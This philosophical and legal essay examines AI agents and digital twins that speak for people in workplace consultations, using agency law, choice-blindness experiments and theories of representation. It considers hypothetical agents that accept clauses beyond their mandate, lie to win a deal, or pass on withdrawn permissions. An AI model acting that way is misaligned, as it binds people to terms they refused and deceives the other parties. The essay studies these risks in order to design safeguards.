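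Some of these people may have found that the agent's reasons expressed their values better than their first answer did. One participant said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Others may have deferred to a fluent explanation. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it detected the shift only because people had answered before they saw the recommendation. If Maria reads her agent's account of why it accepted a clause and then presses "approve", nobody can tell what she would have said without it. It would be better to show her the clause and take her answer before showing her what the agent did.

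The participants disagreed about how much power such an agent should have. One trusted it more than a doctor or relatives who would try to keep her alive regardless, while others wanted a doctor or another person to make the final decision. One said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it. Another would first want to know who owned it.

Unlike Maria's agent, an agent for resuscitation decisions would start work when its principal can no longer object, so Runciman's condition fails at that point. The American Law Institute's rules reflect this concern by normally ending an agent's authority when the principal loses capacity, unless the principal has said otherwise in writing beforehand. Requiring a human to approve each decision would replace some of the lost control, but the patient would have to choose that human while still able to.

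### Why dismissal may not reach everyone

In agency law, a principal can almost always revoke an agent's actual authority, even after promising not to. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. One exception is that shareholders can make some voting proxies irrevocable. This could matter for a 2025 proposal by Fulay and others to let AI representatives vote on shareholders' behalf, because shareholders with an irrevocable AI proxy would lack the power to dismiss it, which is part of what defines a delegate.

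An agent's authority can also end before anyone revokes it, if circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. With the workers' meeting about rotas, for example, a friend acting for Maria would probably hear about such a change and call her, but a software agent working from her Monday briefing wouldn't know there was anything to ask.

Revoking a delegate's actual authority doesn't end their apparent authority, which lasts as long as the other side can reasonably believe the delegate still has actual authority. If Maria dismisses her friend but doesn't tell the developer, the friend's acceptance that afternoon might still bind her. She therefore has to notify both the friend and the developer.

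If her agent is software, she may have many more recipients to notify and no list of them. The agent might ask a second agent to check the rota and a third to summarize the draft. A human agent may appoint such subagents only with authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what they do. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when a user withdraws consent partway through a task, other agents may carry on as if it still held, and companies may already have stored the user's data. For example, if an agent fails to book one restaurant and then books another, the first may already have the user's address. The warning comes from expert discussion, not from measurements of how often this happens, but it follows from the fact that each recipient has its own copy of the permission and no reason to check whether it is still valid.

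Suppose Maria dismisses her agent at six o'clock. At five, it had told the mediator that she would accept reports to the agency, and had mentioned the reprimand to explain why the worker must hear first. The dismissal prevents further acceptances if the meeting's software checks her register of permissions before each one. It can also cancel the five o'clock acceptance if the meeting treated that acceptance as provisional. But the agency will still know about the reprimand. Maria's only reliable protection against such disclosures is to limit in advance what the agent may reveal.

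### A mandate for Maria's agent

Maria could settle most of these points in a one-page document before her shift. She approves the text herself, and the developer and the other parties receive everything except her private notes.

| Part of the mandate | Terms |
|---|---|
| May accept | Reports to the agency about missed doses or short visits, if the assistant tells the worker first; changes in wording that don't affect who learns what, when they learn it or what can happen to the worker |
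| May accept in an emergency | Alerts to an on-call nurse that a client needs insulin, without the worker's name, until the next meeting |
| Must refuse | Any report to the agency before the worker has heard, outside that emergency |
| Must refer back | Anything about families, recordings, discipline or shifts; any clause that the mandate doesn't mention; the final draft as a whole |
| While it waits | The meeting records "no answer yet", which counts as neither a yes nor an abstention |
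| May disclose | Her objections and general reasons, but not the reprimand or her visit notes |
| May not do | Pass its authority or her notes to another agent |
| Must report | By the end of the day, with the exact text of each clause it accepted; Maria gives her own answer to each clause before she sees the agent's |
| Time to object | Three days after she opens the report, during which every acceptance is provisional |
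| Lapses | After fourteen days, or earlier if she dismisses it, if the workers adopt a common position, or if the provider changes the model |

The mandate also makes the agent a delegate rather than a trustee on family reports, because Maria objects to them on principle. If the developer offers longer visits in return for family reports, the agent has to bring her the offer. It can't accept, however attractive the trade looks, and it shouldn't refuse either, because she may want to bargain.

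Suppose the meeting adopts the clause under which the worker and the agency hear at the same moment. The mandate requires the agent to refuse. If it accepts anyway, the meeting's software should block the acceptance. If the software fails too, nobody at the meeting could reasonably believe that the agent had authority to accept, because they have all already seen her terms. The acceptance should therefore not count as hers unless she later ratifies it.

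The rule on lapsing is the weakest part. The agent can't detect that the workers have adopted a position, so somebody has to record it in the register. Until they do, the agent will keep accepting clauses on Monday's terms. The fourteen-day limit and the three days for objections restrict the damage this can cause. Maria could shorten both, but she would then have to renew the mandate more often, and she wanted an agent because she has little time.

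Her safeguards slow the other parties down too. If forty workers all send agents that refer the final draft back to them, the consultation can't finish in one afternoon. The developer could hold one meeting to narrow the options and a vote a week later in which the workers answer for themselves. The agency would have to wait before hiring staff to handle reports, but it would know which clauses each agent could accept and when each acceptance became final.

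## Endorsement after the fact as a test

Suppose every safeguard fails, and Maria's agent accepts the clause under which the worker and the agency hear at the same moment. She reads about it that evening and presses "approve". People might take her approval as evidence that the agent had represented her after all. Or they might treat it as an act, like signing a form, that binds her to the clause from now on.

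Maria's commitment to a clause does not imply that her agent represented her accurately, or vice versa. She may decide that she can live with a clause her agent should not have accepted, which commits her to it even though the agent misread her. She may also say that the agent "sounds just like me" without looking at the clause. Her remark is some evidence about the agent, but it does not commit her to the clause.

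### How approval can bind

In agency law, approving an agent's unauthorized act afterwards is called ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as the principal's one-sided expression of assent to be bound by the agent's act. If ratification succeeds, the law treats the agent as having had actual authority from the start.

A principal can normally ratify an act only if someone did it on the principal's behalf or claimed to. The American Law Institute reports a case in which a federal court held that four companies could not have ratified another firm's unlawful text message, because that firm neither was their agent nor claimed to be. Maria therefore has nothing to ratify when a persona speaks for night-shift workers in general. The twin is different because the developer presents its answer as Maria's. A program cannot be an agent, as Kleinberger (2011) also notes, so Maria would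 be ratifying the developer's act.

Maria must also know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events. DeMott adds that the approval has to be specific, and gives the example of a man injured in a car accident. His lawyer settled the claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The man recovered $25,000 from a fund for cheated clients, and the other driver's insurer argued that keeping this money ratified the settlement. A Colorado court declined to accept this without further investigation, because nothing he had signed linked the payment to the settlement. If Maria presses "approve" under a summary of the meeting, it is similarly doubtful that she has accepted clause 3.

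DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, since Maria could keep the other side waiting while she sees whether a better draft comes along. German law lets the other side demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. In the United States, the other side can withdraw before she ratifies. Most legal systems also stop her from keeping only the parts of a deal that she likes. If her agent won longer visits by falsely claiming that forty colleagues would resign, ratifying the deal could make her answerable for the lie.

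### Harm that has already happened

A principal who ratifies an unauthorized act can lose the right to sue over it. In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (Supreme Court of California, 1972), Joyce Rakestraw's husband had forged her signature on a $75,000 loan secured on her land, and most of the money went into a supermarket. She learned of the forgery within days, and a lawyer advised her to report it. Instead, once her husband allowed it, she went to the supermarket daily, claimed to own it and demanded shares. Three years later, when the business and the marriage had failed and the lender sued, she sought damages from an associate of her husband who had allegedly vouched for the signature. A jury awarded her $30,000, but the court overturned the award. It held that her conduct had ratified the forgery and so released the associate from liability to her, though ratification does not remove criminal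 liability.

The court also required approval to be voluntary. It doesn't count if the principal gives it only to reduce her losses, or because the agent threatened or misled her. If the agency has already rebuilt its rotas around the rule, and Maria will lose her Saturdays unless she goes along, she may be approving only to limit the damage.

Suppose the developer turns on the reports on 1 March because the twin accepted them. Maria loses two shifts because of a report about a short visit. She first hears of the rule on 20 March and likes it. Her approval can commit her to the rule, and may waive her complaint about the lost pay. But a machine still reported on her for nineteen days when she had no chance to refuse. She also cannot waive anything for Ana, whom the agency disciplined over the same visit. Under the California Civil Code, as published by Justia, nobody can retroactively validate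 an unauthorized act at the expense of third persons without their consent.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that consent can justify an act whether it comes before or after, which gives later approval more moral power than most philosophers allow. On this account, the person must not mind the act in either case, in the sense of giving up any right to complain or claim compensation. Being glad of the result is not enough. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be glad and still demand payment for your wet belongings. Maria can likewise welcome the rule and still want her two shifts back, so a single "approve" button leaves it unclear what she has given up.

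Critics object that someone might die before approving, which would make the rightness of an act depend on luck. Chwang replies that prior consent depends on luck too, for instance when a meddler deceives a surgeon about what the patient said. If we judge people by what they could reasonably expect, we can excuse both the surgeon and someone who had good grounds to expect approval. This helps the developer very little, because the grounds for expecting Maria's approval would have to come from a forecast, with all the problems of hypothetical consent. The developer could also have asked Maria first, instead of making her carry the risk that the forecast is wrong.

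Chwang also takes seriously the objection that later approval would license mind control, because someone could do what they liked to you and then make you approve of it. A proxy can have a mild version of this effect without anyone intending it.

### When the statement produces the approval

In the resuscitation study by Sim and colleagues, people later agreed with nine of the nineteen recommendations that contradicted their first choice. Those participants at least knew they had first answered differently. If the developer shows Maria only a finished statement headed "your position", she may not notice any difference from her own view.

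Psychologists study this with a method called choice blindness, in which they secretly swap a person's answer and see whether the person objects. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried it during a Swedish election campaign. People rated twelve statements on which the left and right coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol taxes. The experimenter secretly covered 113 people's answers with a sheet whose answers put them in the opposite camp, then asked them to explain some of the altered answers. They corrected only 22% of those they discussed. When the experimenter added up the sheet, 92% of the 113 had a total that contradicted their original politics, and all of these people endorsed it as their own.

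Participants who corrected an answer thought they had made a mistake themselves, such as misreading the statement, and only one suspected a trick. People who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at noticing. Maria might similarly find a strange answer under her name and assume she had briefed her agent badly.

Acceptance rates vary between studies. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) reversed 277 answers by 140 people, who accepted 51.6% of the reversals. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people corrected 58.4% of the manipulated answers. A report for the Swedish research funder Riksbankens Jubileumsfond describes the effect as also very prevalent around elections in Mexico, Chile and Colombia.

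*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the closest experiment to reviewing a proxy. Fifty people chose the better of two AI replies and then justified their choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected reply under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, but a developer who counts clicks would record an approval either way. Maria would probably read a rule about her job more carefully than these participants, who had no stake in the replies.

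Accepting a false answer can also change what people think. In the 2018 experiment, people rated the same issues again a week later. Their ratings had crossed the scale's midpoint for 41% of the reversed answers they had accepted, compared with 12% of the unaltered answers. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people mostly accepted reversals of views they held less confidently. Among all reversed answers, including those people had corrected, the figure was about 26%, still twice that for unaltered answers. The immediate shift was larger among people who had explained the false answer as well as acknowledging it. A review page that asks "Why do you agree with your agent?" could therefore increase agreement as well as record it.

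The developer might have a model check the approvals instead. Wu also calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen a reply they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when the prompt still included its earlier reasoning and 51.7% of the time when it included only its choice. When Wu explicitly pressed models to abandon a choice they had actually made, the median model abandoned it 91% of the time.

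### Vague text, familiar rules and silence

People can also approve of a statement because it fits nearly everyone. Psychologists have known of this effect, called the Barnum or Forer effect, since 1949. As *Personal Validation Effect in LLM Use* (2024) explains, people accept vague descriptions as uniquely true of themselves, and often rate a description higher when they think it is personalized, even when the content is identical. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition* (2024), people generally found fictitious predictions about their own behaviour convincing, whether these supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality test. Those who received negative predictions found them less valid.

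Suppose Maria's proxy writes, "I care deeply about my clients, and I can accept oversight as long as it is fair." The statement is flattering, and most care workers would agree with it. But the developer can't learn from it whether Maria wants to hear about a report before the agency does.

Maria may also come to approve of the rule over time. After a year, she may have arranged her rounds to avoid reports and forgotten how the first months felt. Chwang discusses the worry that people remember the past too fondly or dismiss what they went through, and replies that they can be just as wishful about the future when they consent in advance. That seems right as a defence of later consent in principle, but Maria's approval after a year is evidence of what she thinks of a rule she has got used to, and the proxy was supposed to track what she thought before the rule. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be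 Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the related step from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". A developer who takes that step on Maria's behalf could justify almost any rule that people eventually get used to.

Silence is the least demanding kind of approval. Under a US rule, people can undo mistakes they make with another party's program only if the program gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) advises companies to provide such a review step, because a customer who could have corrected an error and chose not to has arguably adopted the transaction. This reasoning holds only if the customer noticed the error. The Swedish participants in 2018 had a "change" button beside every answer, yet they left half of the reversed answers uncorrected. On Habermolt, few users ever revised what their agents wrote, and nobody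 knows how many looked at it.

Legal systems disagree about whether a principal's silence ratifies what an agent has done. An early version of a set of European contract principles treated failure to reply in time as ratification, but a later version reversed this. DeMott accepts that silence can sometimes show consent, for instance when past dealings give the principal reason to know that the other side will take it that way. For Maria, the effect of silence should depend on the mandate she gave her agent. If the agent accepted something within that mandate, her silence leaves in place authority she had already given, but if it went further, she had given no such authority and the German rule is safer.

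### Twelve people and their energy agents

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) shows how several of these effects may combine. Twelve people in the UK each helped design an agent to represent them on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their answers to a survey about their values, personality and home. In an online interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered three test questions and commented on their agent's answers to the same questions. If an answer was badly wrong, the software revised the description and the agent answered again.

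Afterwards, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. One agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed. Fell then compared people's answers to new scenarios with the answers their agents gave separately. Some agents leaned the same way as their principal in every scenario, and others in almost none.

The agents' errors had a pattern. They never chose "neither", as people sometimes did, and they were more likely to express strong views. When a question asked for a number, people's answers varied widely while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when there is little renewable power, whenever an agent and its principal leaned opposite ways, the agent was in favour and the principal was against. The agents argued from principles such as transparency, while one person who opposed a different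 proposal was thinking of a sick child who might not be able to get warm.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The interview tested only a few questions, and people could have a bad answer fixed, so most of them finished having seen their agent succeed. They had also watched the developer add details about them, which probably made general answers seem more personal. They may have valued the agent more because they had helped to build it (the IKEA effect). The agents also often voiced social concerns that people like to be seen to share. One participant wanted a discounted tariff for struggling households to charge more at busy times, partly to discourage people from sitting and watching television. When the agent pointed out that some households can't easily change their habits, the participant said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

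The study is small and used one model, and Fell warns against reading its counts as measurements. It also tested agents on a topic few people have settled views about. One participant opposed a discounted tariff in the interview, so the software added this to the description, and the agent later opposed a similar proposal. By then the participant was neutral. Fell concludes that the second survey cannot be treated as a fixed truth for scoring the agents.

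This point is important, but it doesn't account for the results. If people had merely wavered, their disagreements with their agents should have gone in both directions, and the twelve agents would not have resembled one another more than twelve people do. No participant could have seen this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

The evidence for what causes the overtrust is less direct. No participant in the study rated an agent built for someone else, so we can't tell how much their approval depended on the agent being built for them.

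### A blind test

A better test would supply that comparison. The developer could run it on clauses from old drafts, before Maria's agent goes to any meeting.

1. Maria answers each clause herself and gives her reasons. She does this before she sees any proxy's statement, so that she isn't explaining an answer somebody handed her.
2. She reads several statements about each clause in random order, without knowing who or what they represent. One comes from her own proxy and the others from proxies of other care workers. All are about equally long, and an editor has removed details that would identify anyone, such as the reprimand.
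3. For each statement, she says whether it could stand as her answer. "No" takes one click and needs no explanation, and the developer never shows the agency any worker's individual answers.
4. Ten days later, she answers the clauses again without seeing the statements or her earlier answers.

It also helps to show her a version of her own proxy's statement with the verdict reversed, and to warn her that some statements contain errors. If she accepts both the original and the reversed version, she is probably not reading closely enough for either approval to count.

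Suppose that people endorse their own proxy's statements 85% of the time. This sounds impressive until the developer finds that they endorse strangers' proxies 70% of the time. Before the test, the developer gives even odds that Maria's proxy captures something particular to her. If it does, she will endorse 85% of its statements, and if it doesn't, 70%, as with a stranger's. After one endorsement, the probability that it does is

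$$\frac{0.5\times 0.85}{0.5\times 0.85+0.5\times 0.70}\approx 0.55.$$

The table gives the same calculation for other results, assuming that Maria judges each statement independently.

| Result | Probability that the proxy captures something particular to Maria |
|---|---|
| She endorses one statement | 55% |
| She rejects one statement | 33% |
| She endorses 17 of 20 | 77% |
| She endorses 14 of 20 | 19% |

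One rejection tells the developer more than one endorsement, because rejections are rarer. That is another reason to make them easy.

The developer can also learn more from each endorsement by making the statements more specific. If people endorsed strangers' statements only 30% of the time but still endorsed their own proxy's 85% of the time, one endorsement would raise the probability to 74%, nearly as much as 17 endorsements of 20 vague statements would. The best clauses to use are those on which the workers' own answers differ. Fell's agents did best where people agreed, and a proxy can earn approval on clauses where people agree without knowing anything about its principal.

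Averages can hide the fact that some people approve of everything. Suppose half the workers endorse every statement, and the rest endorse 70% of their own proxy's statements and 40% of strangers'. The averages are again 85% and 70%. But an endorsement from a worker in the more selective group raises the probability from 50% to 64%, while one from a worker who endorses everything leaves it at 50%. The developer therefore needs to know how often Maria herself endorses strangers' statements.

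Her earlier and later answers help with interpreting an endorsement. Suppose her proxy accepted a clause and she endorsed its statement blind.

| Her answer before | Her answer ten days later | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | The proxy was right about her verdict |
| Accept | Refuse | Her view is unsettled, so ask again before relying on it |
| Refuse | Refuse | The statement won her over only briefly, or she misread it |
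| Refuse | Accept | She changed her mind, perhaps because of the statement, so the proxy had not represented her earlier view |

Waiting ten days doesn't remove the statement's influence, since the false answers in the Swedish experiment still had an effect after a week. To measure that influence, the developer could have some workers answer twice without reading any statements in between. If 10% of these workers switch to accepting a clause, compared with 25% of those who read a proxy's argument for it, the argument probably accounts for the 15-point difference. The workers who read it may have learned something rather than been misled, but the developer can't cite their new answers as proof that the proxy had represented their earlier views correctly.

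Even a very good result on the blind test would not commit Maria to anything. The developer has to hide which statement the proxy wrote during the test, but Maria can ratify an agreement only if she knows what her agent accepted and what has happened since. She therefore has to take the blind test first. The developer can then show her the exact clause, the agent's acceptance of it and every report the assistant has made under it, and ask whether she accepts the clause from today. The developer should ask separately whether she also gives up any claim for the nineteen days in March, and treat a blank answer as "no".

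## Objections to being spoken for by a machine

Suppose Maria's twin passes the blind test on every clause, and the developer never counts its answers as her consent. At the afternoon meeting, the twin tells the agency what she would have said, for the same reasons and in almost the same words. Maria hears about this in the evening and is angry, though she can't complain that the twin misrepresented her. So either her anger is misplaced, or a machine can wrong people by speaking for them even when it is accurate.

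### What the words do in the room

*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) describes Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote semi-fictional first-person accounts of Native women's lives. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to step aside because they thought her books disempowered Native authors. Nobody questioned her intentions, and she agreed to step aside.

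Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether listeners believe them, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged people have often strengthened the oppression of those they spoke for. She concludes that good research is necessary for speaking on someone's behalf but never sufficient. Her argument therefore applies even to a perfectly accurate proxy, whereas standpoint epistemology mainly gives reasons to doubt that a proxy could be that accurate.

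In "The Problem of Speaking for Others", Linda Alcoff judges a statement made on others' behalf mainly by where it goes and what it does there. In 1989, after Manuel Noriega annulled Panama's elections, President George H. W. Bush declared that the Panamanian people had spoken and wanted Noriega out. Even if he was right about what most Panamanians wanted, his statement helped to justify the invasion he went on to plan, which they hadn't asked for.

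The twin's words may also have a different effect from Maria's. If Maria tells the agency in person that the worker must hear first, her managers learn that a night worker is willing to confront them, and a colleague in the room may decide to speak up too. If the twin produces the same sentence, the managers learn only that the developer's software predicts an objection.

Alcoff thinks that speaking for people and speaking about them are hard to separate, because anyone who describes another person's needs also shapes how others see that person. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), a course handout on her essay, asks whether there is really no difference between the two. With a proxy, the difference can be large, and the developer controls it. The wording "Our model predicts that Maria would object to clause 3" invites questions about the model, but "I object to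 clause 3", written in Maria's voice, does not.

A label saying that an AI wrote the statement would help only a little. Alcoff criticizes speakers who open with a few facts about their own background as a disclaimer, because listeners must then work out how that background affects what follows. The developer would need to explain that the twin's information about Maria comes from notes she wrote for her employer, and that the company presenting the twin wants to sell the assistant.

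Alcoff rejects the view that people should speak only for themselves, because it would excuse privileged people from opposing injustice and because she doubts that anyone can speak without affecting others. Her example of speaking for others is Rigoberta Menchú, a Quiché woman from Guatemala who spoke abroad for all the country's Indigenous communities while the army was massacring them. Alcoff prefers speaking *with* people where possible. Otherwise, she wants speakers to question their urge to speak, examine how their position affects what they say, stay open to criticism and consider the effects of speaking. These tests overlap with the duties Salkin assigns to self-appointed representatives.

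### Having interests and making demands

A different objection concerns who may make a claim. Rawls (1985) writes in *Justice As Fairness* that citizens of a democracy see themselves as "self-originating sources of valid claims". On this view, a citizen's demands have weight even if they don't derive from a duty owed to society. Rawls contrasts this with societies where a person's claims count only if they follow from such duties or from a place in the social hierarchy. In the extreme case of slavery, a law against cruelty could protect slaves, but it rested on the interests of slaveholders or of society, because slaves could make no claims of their own.

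Maria's situation is nothing like slavery, but the example separates two things that usually go together: having other people take your interests into account and being able to insist that they do. An accurate twin can help with the first.

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, draws a similar distinction using the example of a man standing on your foot. You could get him to notice your pain, perhaps just by grimacing, or you could demand that he move, which gives him a reason only if he accepts your authority to demand it. Darwall then imagines someone who scrupulously avoids everyone's feet but denies that anybody has the authority to demand this. He never hurts anyone, but he doesn't respect them as persons. A developer would treat Maria the same way by using a perfect twin to find and remove every clause she would object to, while denying that she had the authority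 to demand any change.

The authority to make a demand includes the authority to drop it. If you promise to help a friend move house, other people can criticize you for not turning up. But Darwall (2013) points out in *Bipolar Obligation* that only your friend has the standing to insist on the promise, release you from it, expect an apology or forgive you. This helps to explain why an unauthorized proxy, like anyone else, may point out that the draft might wrong Maria but may not release the agency from what it owes her.

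Someone might reply that people constantly act on predictions about each other without disrespect. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, describes parents who urge their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli over her protests. They fail to respect her even if they are right about her health. But if they cook broccoli because they correctly predict that she will want it, they seem merely considerate, partly because she can still leave it on the plate.

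The objection depends on what Maria can do after the twin has spoken. She keeps all her authority if the developer uses the twin's answers to prepare a better draft and then asks her, but she loses some of it if the meeting settles the rule while she is asleep, even if the rule suits her well.

Rawls's own theory has imaginary parties choose principles of justice on behalf of real citizens, but only as what he calls a "device of representation" for working out what the principles should be. Real citizens can then use those principles to examine their institutions together, and the imaginary parties don't take over anyone's part in that discussion.

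### The message that someone need not come

In a 2000 article on expressive theories of law, Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes argued that actions have public meanings that can differ from what the actor intended. Treating people in a way that expresses contempt or denies their equal standing can wrong them even if it does no further harm. By simulating Maria, the developer may be telling her that the meeting doesn't need her.

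Whether simulating people insults them depends on the arrangement. If the agency's managers attend in person and the developer simulates only the night workers, the workers can reasonably conclude that they rank lower. They have no such reason if everyone sends an agent because no hour suits them all. Greater accuracy may make the insult worse. While Maria's twin is poor, the developer has an obvious reason to invite her as well, but if the twin is perfect, she seems to have nothing to add.

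This objection is weaker than the one about standing, because social meanings vary and can change. Few people now think that voting by post shuts someone out of an election, and sending an agent could one day seem just as ordinary. The developer could also change the meaning by explaining that the twin was only a test and inviting Maria to the next meeting, though an explanation would not be enough if the rule had already taken effect.

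### When others operate the model

The agency could also use the twin before the meeting. In 2022, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced the term "mimetic model" for a model that simulates how a particular person acts, such as a chess program that plays like a certain player. They distinguish the person being modelled from whoever operates the model. An opponent could practise against such a program before the real game.

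Suppose the agency wants Maria to accept family reports. It tries 200 offers on her language-model twin and brings her the least generous one that the twin accepts. She reads the offer and agrees to it. She has consented, and the twin predicted her answer correctly, but the agency knew the least she would accept before she said anything. This harm grows with the twin's accuracy, because a bad model of Maria would be much less useful for bargaining against her.

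An accurate model of a person can also reveal what that person would rather keep private. Maria may think her manager is a coward and choose not to say so. A model that reports this would be right about her opinion but would take away her choice about whether to voice it.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "digital duplicate" for a partial digital recreation of a real person. In one article, they ask whether such duplicates could make people less scarce and therefore less valuable. This might happen to Maria in a practical sense. The developer needs a night worker's view to make the assistant work and currently has to ask one. If a duplicate can supply that view at any hour, she and her colleagues lose some of their bargaining power. In another article, Danaher and Nyholm propose conditions for using duplicates, including the person's informed consent. The British bill on digital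 twins would similarly require explicit consent.

### Which parts of democracy to keep for people

The objections so far leave Maria free to send an agent. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would restrict even agents that people choose. They surveyed projects in mid-2024 and found language models in four roles: summarizing what people say, combining opinions into a joint statement, facilitating discussion, and representing individuals by predicting their judgments. The 2025 version reports that newer projects still fit these roles.

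In one project, GPT-4 predicted how each participant would judge any proposed statement, including ones it had just generated. When participants later saw the statement assigned to them, 84% thought it captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

Lazar and Manuali's objection would apply even if the figure were 100%. They argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, apart from the decisions they produce, and that automating them loses that value. A society whose members are unequal and disagree deeply also needs fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests, and models should not replace these. They conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions.

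A vote illustrates the second reason. A citizen on the losing side can watch the count and know that she herself voted no. If a model predicts everyone's votes instead, she has to trust whoever runs it, even if every prediction is correct.

They are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account. A model could explain the draft to Maria before her shift, or help night workers find each other and compare rotas.

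This objection concerns democratic government, so it doesn't automatically apply to a company's consultation. It also seems too broad if it excludes an agent that only delivers an answer Maria has already given, since such an agent works much like a postal ballot. It is more persuasive when the agent has discretion, because the agent then makes part of the decision for her.

### An experiment on speaking for oneself

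In a preregistered experiment, Anthis and colleagues tested how people feel about the difference. They recruited Americans through an online research platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed the responses of the 746 who finished and passed an attention check. Each person took part in three processes, in random order, on randomly chosen AI safety topics. Each process divided a budget among four priorities.

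In the direct discussion, the participant debated four AI agents playing other people, while another program wrote the budget. In the second process, an agent asked the participant three questions and then joined the discussion in their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget from those answers and four simulated interviews.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. They gave speaking for themselves an average of 7.6, the agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They also rated their satisfaction during and after each process, and answered a questionnaire on procedural justice, which asked, for example, whether the process had upheld ethical and moral standards. The table gives each process's advantage over the single AI in standard deviations.

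| Measure | Speaking oneself | Agent | Share of the advantage that the agent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final comparison of all three | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Satisfaction after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Procedural justice | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues emphasize the 68% and 82% figures. The other two satisfaction measures are less favourable to the agent, particularly the ratings people gave during the discussion.

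Perceived procedural justice did not differ significantly between speaking for oneself and using an agent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, so if people find speaking for themselves fairer, the difference is probably small.

Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say. Their answers to these two questions explained almost none of the satisfaction gap, so people seem to lose something when an agent speaks for them, even if they think it speaks accurately. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

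This result fits the view that making one's own claims matters apart from accuracy, but several other explanations fit it too. An agent can describe someone's opinion correctly but argue for it badly. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and people whose agents were told to be less cooperative liked the agent process better relative to speaking for themselves. People may also enjoy talking more than being represented. Or they may value the chance to reconsider, since their preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent did. An agent that reported back between rounds might close part of the gap.

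The experiment also can't show whether people objected to the machine or to having anyone speak for them, because it didn't include a human spokesperson. If a human spokesperson had also scored 6.9, the experiment would show no special objection to machines. The other speakers in the direct discussion were all AI agents. Participants split about evenly when asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried in the study.

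For Maria, the most important limit is that everyone had agreed to take part, knew about the agent and briefed it. The fairness ratings therefore count against the idea that most people find such an agent insulting, but they aren't evidence about a twin built in secret. Satisfaction also can't settle whether anyone was wronged, because people can put up with disrespect and can resent things that wrong nobody. A better test would add a group whose answers came from an equally accurate twin, without interviewing them, and tell them about it afterwards.

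### Lawyers, interpreters and people nobody asks

A defender of proxies could say that the objections would also rule out lawyers and interpreters, who speak for people every day while hardly anyone takes offence.

A lawyer whom Maria hires clearly differs from the twin because she chose the lawyer, can give instructions and can end the arrangement. The defender has a better example in the interpreter, whom a court or hospital often assigns without asking the person, and whose translation the person may not be able to check. But the person is usually present, answers each question and can see how others react. The interpreter only translates her answers, while the twin has to produce them for her.

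Interpreters can do serious harm if they answer to someone other than the people they speak for. Alcoff reports that the Guatemalan government and landowners often paid translators to mistranslate the Quiché. Menchú learned Spanish partly so that her people would no longer need others to describe their situation. A language-model proxy that its developer built and runs invites the same suspicion, and even a perfectly accurate one would have to earn the trust of people who can't inspect it.

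Another reply, which is sometimes right, is that being ignored may be worse than being simulated. If the developer would otherwise never think about night workers, a twin that objects to clause 3 could save them from a bad rule, and it would be perverse to refuse to use it out of respect for them. Alcoff's argument against silence supports this reply.

The case for using a simulated night worker is weaker if it takes the place of real ones at the meeting. If nobody has consulted the night workers, they can complain, and others can confirm that the complaint is true. Once the minutes list a simulated night worker among the participants, the agency can answer that the meeting heard their view. The developer can avoid this problem and keep most of the benefit by using the simulation to find faults in the draft and recording that no night worker attended.

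Finally, a person may choose to be spoken for. One participant in the experiment found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in the direct discussion. A worker who speaks the language of the meeting badly, or who freezes when her manager is in the room, may have better reasons to send an agent. If others forbade this to protect her dignity, they would be replacing her judgment with their own, which is what Darwall objects to in paternalism.

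### What Maria's authorization changes

| Objection | What authorization removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone interprets her in front of others | The complaint that she had no say in who does it | The agent still chooses words and emphasis |
| Others make or drop her demands | The whole objection, for demands her mandate covers | Concessions outside the mandate, and acts she can't hand over |
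| The arrangement tells her she isn't needed | The message, if she was free to attend | The message, if an agent was the only way in |
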